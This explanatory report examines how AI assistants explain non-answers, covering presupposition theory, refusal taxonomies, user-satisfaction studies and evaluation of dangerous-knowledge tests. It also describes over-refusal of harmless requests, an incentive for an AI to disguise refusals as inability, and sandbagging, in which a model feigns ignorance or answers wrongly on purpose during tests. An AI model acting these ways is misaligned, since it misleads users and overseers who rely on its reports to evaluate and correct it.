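# Should an AI say why it is not answering?

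## What reasons can an AI have for not answering?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most, but not all, of what people ask them. A reply that does not give what the person asked for is a non-answer, however long or polite it is. An assistant may give one because nobody knows the answer, somebody knows it but the assistant does not, the assistant will not provide it, or the question rests on a mistake. Whether an assistant should distinguish between these reasons in its replies depends partly on how different they are.

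Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant four questions. The first is what a pound will be worth in dollars a year from today, which nobody knows. The second is what year the Hexham branch opened, which is recorded in the bank's archive, but the assistant cannot search it. The third is how much is in the customer's mother's account. The assistant can look up the balance, but the bank allows it to tell only the mother. The fourth is when the bank stopped charging for replacement cards, but the bank has never charged for them.

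"I can't answer that" is a passable reply to all four questions, and not exactly a lie, but the customer's next step is different each time. Searching for next year's exchange rate is pointless. Calling the branch would give them the opening year. To get the balance, they need the mother's help or legal authority to act for her. The question about card charges needs correcting, because there is no date to find.

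### What makes each reason true

Each reason is a claim, so it has conditions under which it is true:

- "Nobody knows" is true when, at the time of the reply, no one has an answer with grounds good enough to settle the question.
- "I don't know" is true when the assistant has no reliable answer available, from its training, from the conversation or from any tool it can use.
- "I won't say" is true when the assistant could provide the answer, or attempt one, and a rule or a judgement stops it.
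- "The question assumes something false" is true when the question could have a correct answer only if some statement were true, and that statement is false.

These claims are about different things: the state of human knowledge, the assistant's own resources, what the assistant is willing to do, and the subject of the question. "I won't say" is a refusal. The other three lead to abstention, in which an assistant doesn't answer because it has no reliable answer to give.

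The conditions overlap. If nobody knows next year's exchange rate, then the assistant doesn't know it either, so "I don't know" is also true. But it is a worse reply than "nobody knows", because listeners tend to assume that a speaker who makes a weak claim was not in a position to make the stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) has a stock example of this inference, in which someone who hears that the knave stole most of the tarts will ordinarily conclude that he did not steal them all. Similarly, a customer who hears "I don't know" may well conclude that somebody else does, and go and ask them.

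An AI can also give a reason that is true but isn't why it declined to answer. Suppose the bank has told its assistant never to discuss currencies, and the assistant replies, "Nobody knows next year's rate." The reply is correct, but the assistant wouldn't have discussed today's rate either. So the stated reason, which the assistant gives or plainly implies, can differ from the true reason, the factor without which the assistant would have answered.

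### Nobody knows yet, and nobody could know

The reply "nobody knows" can go out of date. Until the autumn of 2026, it was the right reply to the question of whether the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic (where the numbers wrap round after some large prime). It says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes this as one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science.

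The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. An assistant whose training data ended that summer, and which can't search the news, would presumably still reply "nobody knows" in November, though that would no longer be true. It could truthfully say that nobody had proved the conjecture when its training data ended, and that it doesn't know what has happened since.

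"Nobody knows" may be false even when the AI gives a date. The file of OpenAI's proof is dated 23 September, but Quanta Magazine reports that rumours of a proof had reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, by 11 September. So for about two weeks at least, "nobody knows" was false and no public source could have shown it. "Nobody has published a proof" would have been true throughout. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models decline to answer, cautiously defines "answer unknown" questions as those without a documented, commonly agreed answer.

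Having an opinion is also different from knowing. Aaronson writes that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, never doubted that it was true, while many colleagues did. Before the proof, an assistant could have reported that disagreement and still said that nobody knew. An assistant may also be able to say that a conjecture is true before anyone can explain why. The day after the release, there was a machine-checked certificate but apparently no human who understood the argument. By the end of the month, according to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Moshkovitz had studied it closely with Khot, Minzer and others and was giving talks on how it works.

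Some questions have answers that no one can find. Some number of people crossed London Bridge on a given Tuesday in 1720, but if no one counted them and no trace survives, no one will recover that number. The Busy Beaver numbers are a stranger example from mathematics. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with n internal states can take before it halts, counting only machines that do halt. Mathematicians have worked out BB(5). BB(230) is also a definite whole number, but the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot prove which one if they are consistent. Aaronson credits that result to Elliot Glazer in October 2026. A decade earlier, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia had shown the same for BB(8000).

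A mathematical question that the accepted axioms can't settle is about as good a case of "nobody could know" as there is, yet a mathematician who accepted stronger axioms might be able to prove more. Whether anyone could know something always depends on the means available, so an assistant that says nobody could know should be able to name what stands in the way. "Nobody could know" is a much bigger claim than "nobody knows yet", and getting it wrong does more harm, because it implies that the person should give up for good. Next year's exchange rate is at the opposite extreme, because anyone who waits a year can look it up.

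### Why neither "yes" nor "no" will do

The customer who asks when the bank stopped charging for replacement cards takes for granted, without claiming it, that the bank used to charge for them. Philosophers of language call this a presupposition, and certain words reliably introduce one. "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presupposes that China used to stockpile them. This presupposition remains if you deny the sentence ("China has not stopped stockpiling metals") or turn it into a question ("Has China stopped?"). Ordinary implications do not survive these changes. For example, "the knave stole the tarts" implies that the knave did something illegal, but "the knave did not steal the tarts" does not.

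P. F. Strawson gave the classic explanation in 1950. Bertrand Russell had held that "The king of France is bald" is false, because part of what it states is that France has a king. Strawson replied that the king's existence is a condition for using the sentence to say anything true or false, not part of what it states (Cohen, 2008, *Strawson*, lecture notes). Since France has no king, the sentence is neither true nor false.

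Now take the old trick question, "Have you stopped beating your father?" Call the sentence "you have stopped beating your father" S, and "you used to beat your father" B. "Yes" asserts S and "no" denies it. By Strawson's definition S can be true only if B is true, and S can be false only if B is true. So whoever gives either reply has accepted B. If B is false, then S is neither true nor false, and both replies miss. (A follower of Russell could insist that "no" is strictly correct, since an innocent person has not done what S describes. Hardly anyone would hear it that way.)

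In *Presuppositions*, Robert Stalnaker (1973) treated presupposing as something speakers do, rather than something sentences do. A speaker presupposes something by acting as if its truth were common ground with the audience. Stalnaker doubted that anyone has clear intuitions about whether statements with false presuppositions have truth values, and his account does not need to settle the matter. It also fits an assistant's situation better than Strawson's does. If the bank's assistant replies "in 2019", it gives a wrong date and also joins the customer in treating the charges as an established fact. The customer may then ask for a refund.

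Diogenes Laertius gives an ancient example of refusing a yes-or-no answer in *Vitae philosophorum*. Alexinus asked the philosopher Menedemus whether he had stopped beating his father. Menedemus replied that he had not been beating him and had not stopped. When Alexinus demanded a plain yes or no, Menedemus said it would be absurd to follow such rules when he could stop his questioner on the threshold.

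Menedemus gave what modern theorists of questions call a "corrective answer", which denies something the question presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* reports Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's definition, on which a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. For instance, someone asked whether there was a quorum at the meeting might reply that the meeting did not take place. Most theorists do not count this as a direct answer, and for the same reason it is a non-answer in the sense used above, though it is often the most useful thing an assistant could say.

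An assistant cannot tell from a question's wording alone whether its premise is false. Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, discusses "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?", which is a trap for an innocent person but a fair question in court for a witness who has already admitted cheating. An assistant therefore needs to know something about the subject before it can give a false premise as its reason for not answering. If it has no information about the bank's past charges, it can only say that it does not know whether there were any. It also needs a way to object. Walton points out that a multiple-choice exam may offer no "none of the above", and an assistant that has to fill in a form with fixed options is in the same position.

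Walton also describes a police interrogation in which an investigator asked a young man with an intellectual disability where he had hidden the murder weapon, in the field or the chimney. He said the chimney. He had never been near the scene, and later admitted that he had picked one of the two answers to please the investigator. This pattern is worth watching for in AI systems trained to be helpful.

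### Cases that strain the scheme

Four reasons do not cover every case, and the most common exception is an ambiguous or incomplete question. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and its owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Somebody knows the answer or could easily find it, the assistant is willing to help, and nothing in the question is false. "I don't know" is the nearest fit, but it suggests that the owner should ask someone else, when the owner can supply the missing fact. The assistant should ask for the weight, or explain the calculation and let the owner finish it. The same applies to a question with several readings, such as one about the voting age that doesn't name a country, even if the assistant knows the voting age in every country.

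An AI may also not answer because it lacks a document or tool. If someone asks for a summary of "the attached contract" but has attached nothing, the request has a false premise in Strawson's sense, since "the attached contract" refers to nothing. If the contract is attached but the assistant can't open that type of file, the assistant lacks an ability rather than a fact. Both cases count as abstention. If the assistant can't search the web because its developer switched the search tool off, it also lacks an ability, but as a result of someone's decision, and a user who wants that decision changed has to find the person who made it. "I have no access to web search here" is true and gives the user something to act on, whereas "That information is unavailable" is less accurate and less helpful.

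None of the four reasons fits questions of taste well. If someone asks for the most beautiful city in Europe, "nobody knows" suggests that there is a fact still to be discovered. An assistant could say that the question falsely assumes exactly one city is the most beautiful, but that is pedantic when the person wants suggestions. The natural reply is that people differ, followed by some of their views. An assistant may also have a reason to hold back besides the lack of a single right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think that calling a pie tasty presupposes having tasted it, and an assistant has never tasted anything.

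An AI can have several reasons for not answering at once. Suppose someone asks for a private individual's home address, and the assistant has no record of it and would not share it if it did. If a factor counts as the true reason only when the assistant would have answered without it, then neither factor counts, because removing one leaves the other. That can't be right, so it is more sensible to treat the two together as the reason, since the assistant would have answered if neither applied. A full reply then mentions both: "I don't have it, and I wouldn't share it if I did." Saying only "I don't have it" is true, but it encourages the person to try again with a search tool.

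### Comparison with the CoCoNot taxonomy

*The Art of Saying No* (2024) is probably the best-known attempt to classify the reasons for not answering. Its dataset is called CoCoNot, for "contextually, comply not", and the non-profit institute Ai2 summarised the work in a post, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024). The researchers objected that earlier work on when models should decline had dealt almost entirely with unsafe requests, and they added four more categories. The table compares their categories with this report's four reasons and splits "incomplete" requests into their two types.

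| Category in CoCoNot | Example | Reply that Ai2 expects | Nearest of the four reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete: false presupposition | When did George Orwell write "Tom Sawyer"? | Identify the mistake and correct it | False premise |
| Incomplete: underspecified | A question that leaves out which country it concerns | Ask for clarification, or cover several possibilities | None |
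| Unsupported | An event later than the model's training data | Acknowledge the limit, and perhaps answer in part | "I don't know" |
| Indeterminate | What is the most iconic moment in aviation history? | Point out that there is no single answer, and perhaps summarise several views | None, for matters of taste |
| Humanizing | What's it like for you being human? | Depends on the product | False premise, or "I won't say" |
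| Unsafe | A request for dangerous misinformation | Decline | "I won't say" |

The two schemes agree fairly well on false premises and unsafe requests. They differ because CoCoNot sorts requests by why a straight answer would be inappropriate, while the four reasons sort replies by what would make the explanation true. A list of requests has no natural place for ordinary ignorance, because ignorance depends on the assistant. Nobody can tell from the question about the Hexham branch whether a given assistant will know the year. The reason for declining a humanizing request can also depend on the assistant. A question about what it is like to be human has a false premise when someone puts it to a general-purpose assistant. A role-playing product may answer it in character, and if it declines, that will usually be because its developer has ruled the topic out.

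Ai2 measured how often each model complied directly with requests that it should not have answered directly. Compliance was lowest for unsafe and indeterminate requests, but it was as high as 30% for incomplete and unsupported ones, even in strong models of the time such as GPT-4. For example, a model asked to draw a diagram of the human nervous system wrote a description instead and did not mention that it could not draw. However, a model that replied "I can't answer that" to every request would get a perfect score, a compliance rate of zero. The compliance rate therefore does not measure whether a model gives the right reason for not answering, although the taxonomy's expected replies do distinguish between reasons.

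### Where an assistant's habits come from

Post-training largely determines what an assistant declines and how it words the reply. Developers start with a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. They train it on example replies, then on people's judgements of which replies are better, and, more recently, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Each stage can change when the model abstains from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one openly published model, Tülu 3, through these stages. In most of their categories, the first two stages made the model abstain more often when it should. But for questions with missing context, training on example replies made it markedly worse at abstaining, possibly because few of the examples had missing context. The final stage reduced abstention again. Training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Ai2 describes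 the risk that a model declines a question about how to break into the car detailing business because it resembles a question about breaking into cars. A refusal may therefore reflect a written policy, or only a pattern in the training examples that nobody intended.

The other influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions from a product's developer that the model sees and the user usually does not. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the system prompt described the situations that call for abstention. Ai2's results were more mixed. Its prompt helped most with unsafe and humanizing requests, but on other requests it occasionally made models comply more. A system prompt can also create a new reason not to answer. If the bank's prompt restricts the assistant to the bank's own products, the assistant won't tell a customer how a fixed-rate mortgage differs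 from a variable one at a rival bank. Without that instruction, which the customer has never seen, the same model would have explained the difference.

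## What does the person asking gain from a stated reason?

A stated reason can save people like the bank customer from taking the wrong next step. Its value depends on how often each possible reason applies, how bad a wrong step would be, and how often the stated reason is true.

### The cost of a wrong next step

Suppose an assistant leaves 100 questions unanswered in a week. After each one, the person asks elsewhere, gives up or rechecks the question. Only one of these is the right choice each time, and a wrong choice wastes ten minutes.

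| True reason | Non-answers | Right next step | Minutes wasted by always asking elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | 40 | Ask elsewhere | 0 |
| "Nobody knows" | 30 | Give up | 300 |
| False premise | 20 | Recheck the question | 200 |
| "I won't say" | 10 | Ask elsewhere | 0 |

If the assistant never gives a reason, and people can't guess it from the question, the best they can do is take the same step every time. Always asking elsewhere would be wrong 50 times and waste 500 minutes. Always giving up would waste 700 minutes, and always rechecking the question would waste 800.

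Now suppose the assistant gives a reason every time, 80% of the reasons are true, and people act on them. Even if every false reason leads to a wrong step, there are 20 wrong steps, which waste 200 minutes. If a share p of the reasons is true, people waste 1,000 × (1 − p) minutes. At p = 0.5 that is 500 minutes, the same as with no reasons, and at lower values of p people waste more time than they would with no reasons.

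An assistant's reasons therefore have to be right more often than the step people would have taken anyway, not just more often than a random pick from the four reasons. In this example, that step is right half the time. If asking elsewhere were right for 90 of the 100 non-answers, reasons that were true 80% of the time could double the wasted time, from 100 minutes to 200.

The formula describes a worst case, because some false reasons are harmless. An assistant that always replies "I don't know" gives the true reason only 40% of the time, but people ask elsewhere, as they would have done anyway, and still waste 500 minutes. Bad reasons do harm when people believe them, and people who have learned that an assistant's reasons are unreliable can ignore them.

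The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but giving up on a question that has an answer may waste far more than ten minutes. Suppose it wastes an hour, and the assistant always gives the true reason except in its ten refusals, when it says "nobody knows". Its reasons are true 90% of the time, but ten people give up when they shouldn't. Together they lose 600 minutes, which is 100 more than would have been lost if the assistant had never given a reason.

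One simplification makes reasons look less useful than they are. "Ask elsewhere" is the right step after both ignorance and refusal, but a customer who asks another member of the bank's staff for the mother's balance will only get another refusal. Someone who hears "I won't say" can also object to the rule, or ask who made it. Nobody thinks of doing that after "I don't know". (An assistant may have security grounds for keeping a reason to itself, which would have to be weighed against these gains.)

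### Explanations help when non-answers are rare

Experiments on this subject mostly measure how people feel about a reply, rather than what they do next. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance, with an AI's reply to each. Some replies were true answers, some were false answers that the researchers had prompted an AI to write, and some were just "I'm unable to answer that question."

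The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no non-answers. Two groups saw two non-answers among their 18 replies, and two groups saw four. In each of these pairs, one group saw the bare sentence and the other saw it with an explanation: that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information, or that it had found conflicting information. (Nahar and colleagues call all of these refusals, though the explained ones amount to abstentions.)

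Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. In the groups that saw two non-answers, explanations raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. In the groups that saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may take an occasional non-answer as caution but repeated ones as incompetence, an impression that explanations can't repair. The repeated wording may also have mattered. Participants who saw two explained non-answers read each explanation once, while those who saw four read each one twice, in nearly the same words. By the second time, an explanation may have looked like boilerplate. The experiment can't separate the two effects. This matters to developers because varied, specific explanations might fix repetitive wording but not the impression of incompetence.

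Even 1.91 is a low score. On average, participants rated answers almost two points higher than non-answers, and they preferred even false answers to explained non-answers. Being fooled doesn't fully explain this preference, because they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, also on a five-point scale. They seem to have valued getting an answer, even one they partly doubted.

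Explanations also made no difference to what participants thought of the system as a whole. After the 18 replies, the five groups gave it similar scores on 13 items covering qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. This is not very surprising, because raising satisfaction by 0.68 points on two of the 18 replies raises the average over all 18 by less than 0.08. When asked separately about AI refusals in general, participants who had seen explanations were less negative, though Nahar and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

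Participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes declined as no more accurate than those of the system that never did. They were right here, because exactly half of the answers in every group were false. If a real assistant declined when it was unsure, the answers it did give would deserve more trust, but it is an open question whether people would learn to trust them more.

Nahar and colleagues also gave participants a short questionnaire measuring their "need for cognitive closure", meaning a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored high rated the system that never declined 0.41 points above the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, so guesses given in place of non-answers would be somewhat more likely to mislead them.

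### People like an evasion more than an explanation

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of declining to answer: a bare denial, a denial with a reason, a reply that steered the person towards something the assistant could discuss, and a reply that stressed that the request was inappropriate. One study covered technical limits and another covered policy restrictions. Participants found the bare denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the replies that steered them elsewhere. The sample was small, about 105 people according to Kireyev's *RAW* (2026), a later study of how users react to refusals.

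*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 480 participants each rated eight replies. The researchers gave every participant a series of questions and a motive for asking each one. For example, a participant might ask how to light a fire without matches, either for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime. Each participant saw four full answers and four kinds of refusal: a bare one, one with an explanation, one that offered a related topic, and one that the researchers call "partial compliance". Partial compliance is a vague reply on the subject that leaves out anything the person could act on, without telling them that anything is missing.

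All four replies did worse than a full answer, whatever the participant's motive. The bare refusal did worst and the vague reply did best. On every positive measure, including satisfaction and helpfulness, the vague reply scored below the full answer by less than half as much as the bare refusal did. The explained refusal ranked between them, slightly ahead of the offer of a related topic, especially on how transparent participants found the reply.

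Participants' favourite non-answer was the vague reply, which hid the fact that it didn't answer the question. "I can't answer that" is more useful to the person because it at least tells them that they still need an answer. A camper who reads some generalities about friction and dry wood may conclude that there is nothing more to know. Participants nevertheless rated the vague reply as more transparent than the bare refusal, so users' impressions are not a reliable guide to how transparent a reply is.

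Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it keeps harmless users engaged without handing dangerous details to the others. That is a real advantage when an assistant can't tell who is asking, but it doesn't require the vagueness to be secret. An assistant could give the same general information and add that it was leaving out the details for safety reasons. Participants might have liked that less, but the experiment didn't include it. They were also playing a part. None of them had to light a fire, so none of them found out that the vague reply was no use. (This matters beyond the experiment if developers train models on ratings like these.)

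### "I can't" is more popular than "I won't"

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from people who had asked their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see replies from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 of these contests. A reply was an "ethical refusal" if the stated reason for declining was safety, law or morality, and a "technical refusal" if it was a lack of information or ability. Technical refusals are therefore mostly abstentions. Pasch had only the wording of the replies to go by, so the stated reasons may not be the true ones.

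| Type of reply | Share of all contests won | Share won against a normal reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal reply | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

After adjusting for which model refused, which model it was compared with and how long its reply was, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21. People who ask for something risky may also be harder to please than people who ask for the price of gold, which these adjustments would not fully account for. But the most likely explanation for the gap is that people dislike "I won't" more than "I can't". Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the person asking, whereas a technical one reflects only a limit of the system. If so, ratings give an assistant an incentive to present a refusal as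 an inability.

Users were less hostile to a refusal when they could see the point of it. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as sensitive or harmful, and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% to 17% of the time when it flagged the prompt as hateful or illicit. About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts, such as requests for mild jokes or for ways to cheat at video games. People seem to care somewhat whether a refusal has a good reason, though a good reason may not be the true one.

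Longer ethical refusals also did better, with a nine-point higher win rate for each standard deviation increase in length. Longer technical refusals did no better than short ones. Both kinds did slightly better when their wording was closer to the prompt. Pasch takes this as support for giving context, reasons or alternatives, but length is a crude measure of explanation, since a long refusal may contain an explanation, an alternative suggestion or a lecture.

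Kireyev studied whether people keep talking to an AI model after it refuses a request. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev compared what users did next in such cases, using public logs of conversations with 15 models and only prompts with some sign of risk. Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

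Kireyev compared short and long refusals for one model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. This fits Pasch's result and has the same weakness, since a long refusal does not necessarily include an explanation. Kireyev offers the comparison only as a check that no single style of refusal was responsible for the effect.

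It is also unclear whether losing fewer users is good. Someone who hears that nobody knows the answer should usually stop asking, and a measure of engagement would count that as a failure. In the logs of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Many other users stayed highly engaged by sending an empty message. This made the model try again and often provide what it had just refused, which taught those users that a refusal meant very little.

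### Satisfaction is not warranted trust

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) uses a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is warranted when it matches what the system can do. If an assistant gives "nobody knows" as its reason for not answering, a person's trust in that reason is warranted when they rely on it about as much as the assistant's record with it justifies. Trust differs from satisfaction, which is only how pleased the person is with the reply.

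People can be satisfied with a stated reason that wastes their time. In the invented example, people who believe reasons that are true 80% of the time save 300 minutes. If the reasons they believe are true only 30% of the time, they can waste 200 minutes more than they would with no reasons. They may be equally satisfied in both cases when they read the reply, because they find out only later whether the next step works.

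Do and Geyer's own experiment shows that being open about doubts can reduce people's trust in a system. They gave 148 people AI-written answers in which some details were probably wrong. One version highlighted the doubtful details, another replaced them with a mark showing that something had been removed, and a third replaced them with something vaguer, such as "another country" for "Paris". People trusted the AI more when it hid the doubtful details than when it highlighted them, and thought the answers were just as good. Some of this extra trust was justified, since the versions without the doubtful details contained fewer errors. But people trusted the highlighted version less even though it gave them more information, since they could have skipped the highlighted parts and been left with much the same reliable text, plus a warning about the rest.

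People can benefit from trusting an AI less. Do and Geyer cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on an AI and made their own judgements more accurate. Measuring accuracy comes closer to testing what a stated reason is for than measuring satisfaction, which the same phrases might have lowered.

Nahar and colleagues found that people can also be satisfied with a reason that isn't true. The researchers chose which questions would get a non-answer, and they had a correct AI-written answer to every one of them. The two explanations used in the experiment, that the AI had not found enough information or had run into a conflict, were therefore false, and Nahar and colleagues warn against reading them as verified reports of what goes on inside a model. When non-answers were rare, the explanations still raised satisfaction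 by more than half a point.

It also made no difference which of the two explanations participants saw, although they call for different next steps. Someone who hears that there wasn't enough information should look for a better source. Someone who hears that the sources conflict should compare them and find out why they disagree. But participants in the experiment only had to rate the reply and go on to the next question, so they had little reason to care which explanation they got or whether it was true. The experiment also left out "nobody knows", false premises and refusals, so it can't show whether people value those reasons differently.

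None of these experiments compared true reasons with false ones. Together they give fairly good evidence that people prefer some explanation to none, at least when non-answers are rare, but almost no evidence about whether people benefit from it. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could create non-answers whose true reasons they control, by removing a document, adding a rule to the system prompt or putting a false premise in the question. They could then give some people the true reason, some a false one and some none, and let them all try to get what they need. If people given false reasons were as satisfied as those given true ones but took longer, satisfaction ratings would be useless for telling good reasons from bad.

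Such a test should also run long enough for people to discover which reasons were false, because some false reasons are much easier to detect than others. If an assistant wrongly claims that a question has a false premise, the person may well notice when they recheck the premise. If it replies "I don't know" to a question that nobody can answer, the person will find out that nobody can by asking around. But someone who is wrongly told that nobody knows will stop looking and may never find out.

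## What do the people overseeing an AI learn from its reasons?

When an AI doesn't answer a question, the developers, testers, auditors and regulators who oversee it need to know why, because each reason is evidence about something different. They usually don't need the answer itself.

Suppose an auditor reads a month of non-answers from the bank's assistant. If it often says "I don't know" to questions about branch history, that suggests it lacks the information, and the bank could connect it to the archive. If it says "I won't say", it is probably following a policy, so the auditor can ask who wrote the rule and whether it is a good one. The assistant may also reply that a question rests on a false premise. If 40 customers ask when the bank stopped charging for replacement cards, and it never did, they may all have read the same misleading leaflet. If the assistant says that nobody knows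 the answer, and that is true, the bank has nothing to fix.

A single refusal rate adds all of these together. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% after an update, the new version may have less knowledge, follow stricter rules or detect more mistaken questions, and only the last is clearly an improvement. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how chatbots discuss political figures, had this problem because its refusal rates included some replies in which the model said it did not know the person. Such a reply may be an honest admission, and it is better than an invented biography, but the refusal rate does not separate it from censorship.

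### How much does the model know?

Confusing ignorance with refusal is most serious in tests of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions about hazardous biology right, gets 10 wrong, and leaves 60 unanswered.

Suppose a model answers 40 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 30 right. If it left the other 60 because it couldn't answer them, its true score is 30%. If it refused them for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, the 40 it answered are a fair sample of the test. It got 75% of those right, so it could probably have got about 45 of the other 60 right too. If the tester assumes nothing about the 60, the model might have been able to answer none of them or all of them, so its true score could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

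If a model answers a share c of all the questions correctly and leaves a share r unanswered, the share it knows is between c and c + r. The estimate from the answered questions alone is c/(1 − r), which Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call "correct given attempted" in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*

True reasons would narrow the range. Suppose the model leaves 60 questions unanswered, replying "I don't know" to 20 and "I won't say" to 40, and every reason is true. It knew the answers to 30 of the 60 questions it did not refuse, or half, so it probably knows about 20 of the 40 it refused, for a total of about 50.

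| True reasons for the 60 non-answers | Best estimate | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 ignorance | 30% | 30% |
| 20 ignorance, 40 refusals | 50% | 30–70% |
| 60 refusals | 75% | 30–90% |

The difference between refusing to answer and not knowing the answer matters for safety because people can sometimes talk a model into revealing information it has withheld, but not information it doesn't have.

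SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had the same problem in April 2026 when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of its tests covers laboratory work on especially dangerous human viruses. The new model refused 0.1% of this test and scored 64.7%. The older models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. If a model refuses exactly 90% of a test and gets 65% of the rest right, it could have scored anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5% had it answered every question.

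For another set of tasks, SecureBio gives two scores, one that counts refusals as zero and one that leaves them out. Both scores can be misleading if a refusal contains part of the answer. The early version of GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then provided much of what the original task required. On one task it declined in every run and still scored above zero.

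The 75% estimate also depends on refusals being unrelated to difficulty, but the most dangerous questions could also be the hardest. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found no significant link between refusal and difficulty in two small models. They asked the models the questions from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, both with and without the answer options. The models refused some questions when the options were missing, but with the options they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest.

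Pan and colleagues propose a way to measure the link on ordinary factual questions. Their "Refusal Index" is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to answer incorrectly. The index is 1 if the model declines most often on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no connection. To estimate it, they ask the model the declined questions again and tell it to answer them all. In the example, 45 right answers out of 60 on this second attempt would suggest the model had declined regardless of difficulty, while five would suggest it mostly didn't know. But a model that declined because it won't discuss hazardous biology may refuse again, even when told to answer.

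All of these calculations assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that it can distort decisions about releasing and governing a model. A sandbagging model might reply "I don't know" when it does know, and the tester would then record 30% when the true figure was much higher. If it also gave wrong answers on purpose, the 10 wrong answers in the example would not show that it lacked the knowledge, and the upper limit would rise from 90% to 100%. An open refusal does less damage to the test, because the tester can see which answers are missing.

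A model may sandbag because of something it was told. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that in the study that coined the term, the system prompt told the model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. In another study, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right, and it scored lower than it did without that warning. A developer who wanted a model to look harmless could write a similar instruction, so a tester needs to see the system prompt as well as the score.

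### Which layer stopped the answer?

"I won't say" sounds like one speaker's decision, but at least three layers of an AI product can stop an answer:

- **The model's training.** Post-training has made the model likely to refuse requests of that type.
- **The system prompt.** The product's developer has given the model an instruction, such as the bank's rule against discussing other banks' products.
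- **A separate filter.** Another program, often a small AI model called a classifier, checks the user's message before the model gets it, or the model's reply before the user sees it.

Different people may control different layers. If the bank's assistant won't explain mortgages, the bank can rewrite its own system prompt, but it can't retrain a model it rents from another company. Filters can also account for a large share of refusals. In a test of AI agents on biotechnology research, *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) found that the most common trigger for refusals was a filter run by the model's provider, which acted before the model started to reason about the task.

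Overseers can't compare models fairly unless they know whether the model or a safety filter stopped a response. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's figure included prompts that safety filters had blocked, and those filters were off for GPT-5.5. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well the released version of GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts.

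A model can report some causes of a missing answer more easily than others. It receives the system prompt as text, so it could quote the rule that applies. It has no comparable record of its training, only the habits that training produced. It may have no information about a filter. The model never runs if the filter blocks the user's message, and if the filter blocks the reply, the model has already answered and nothing in the text it received shows that the answer didn't arrive.

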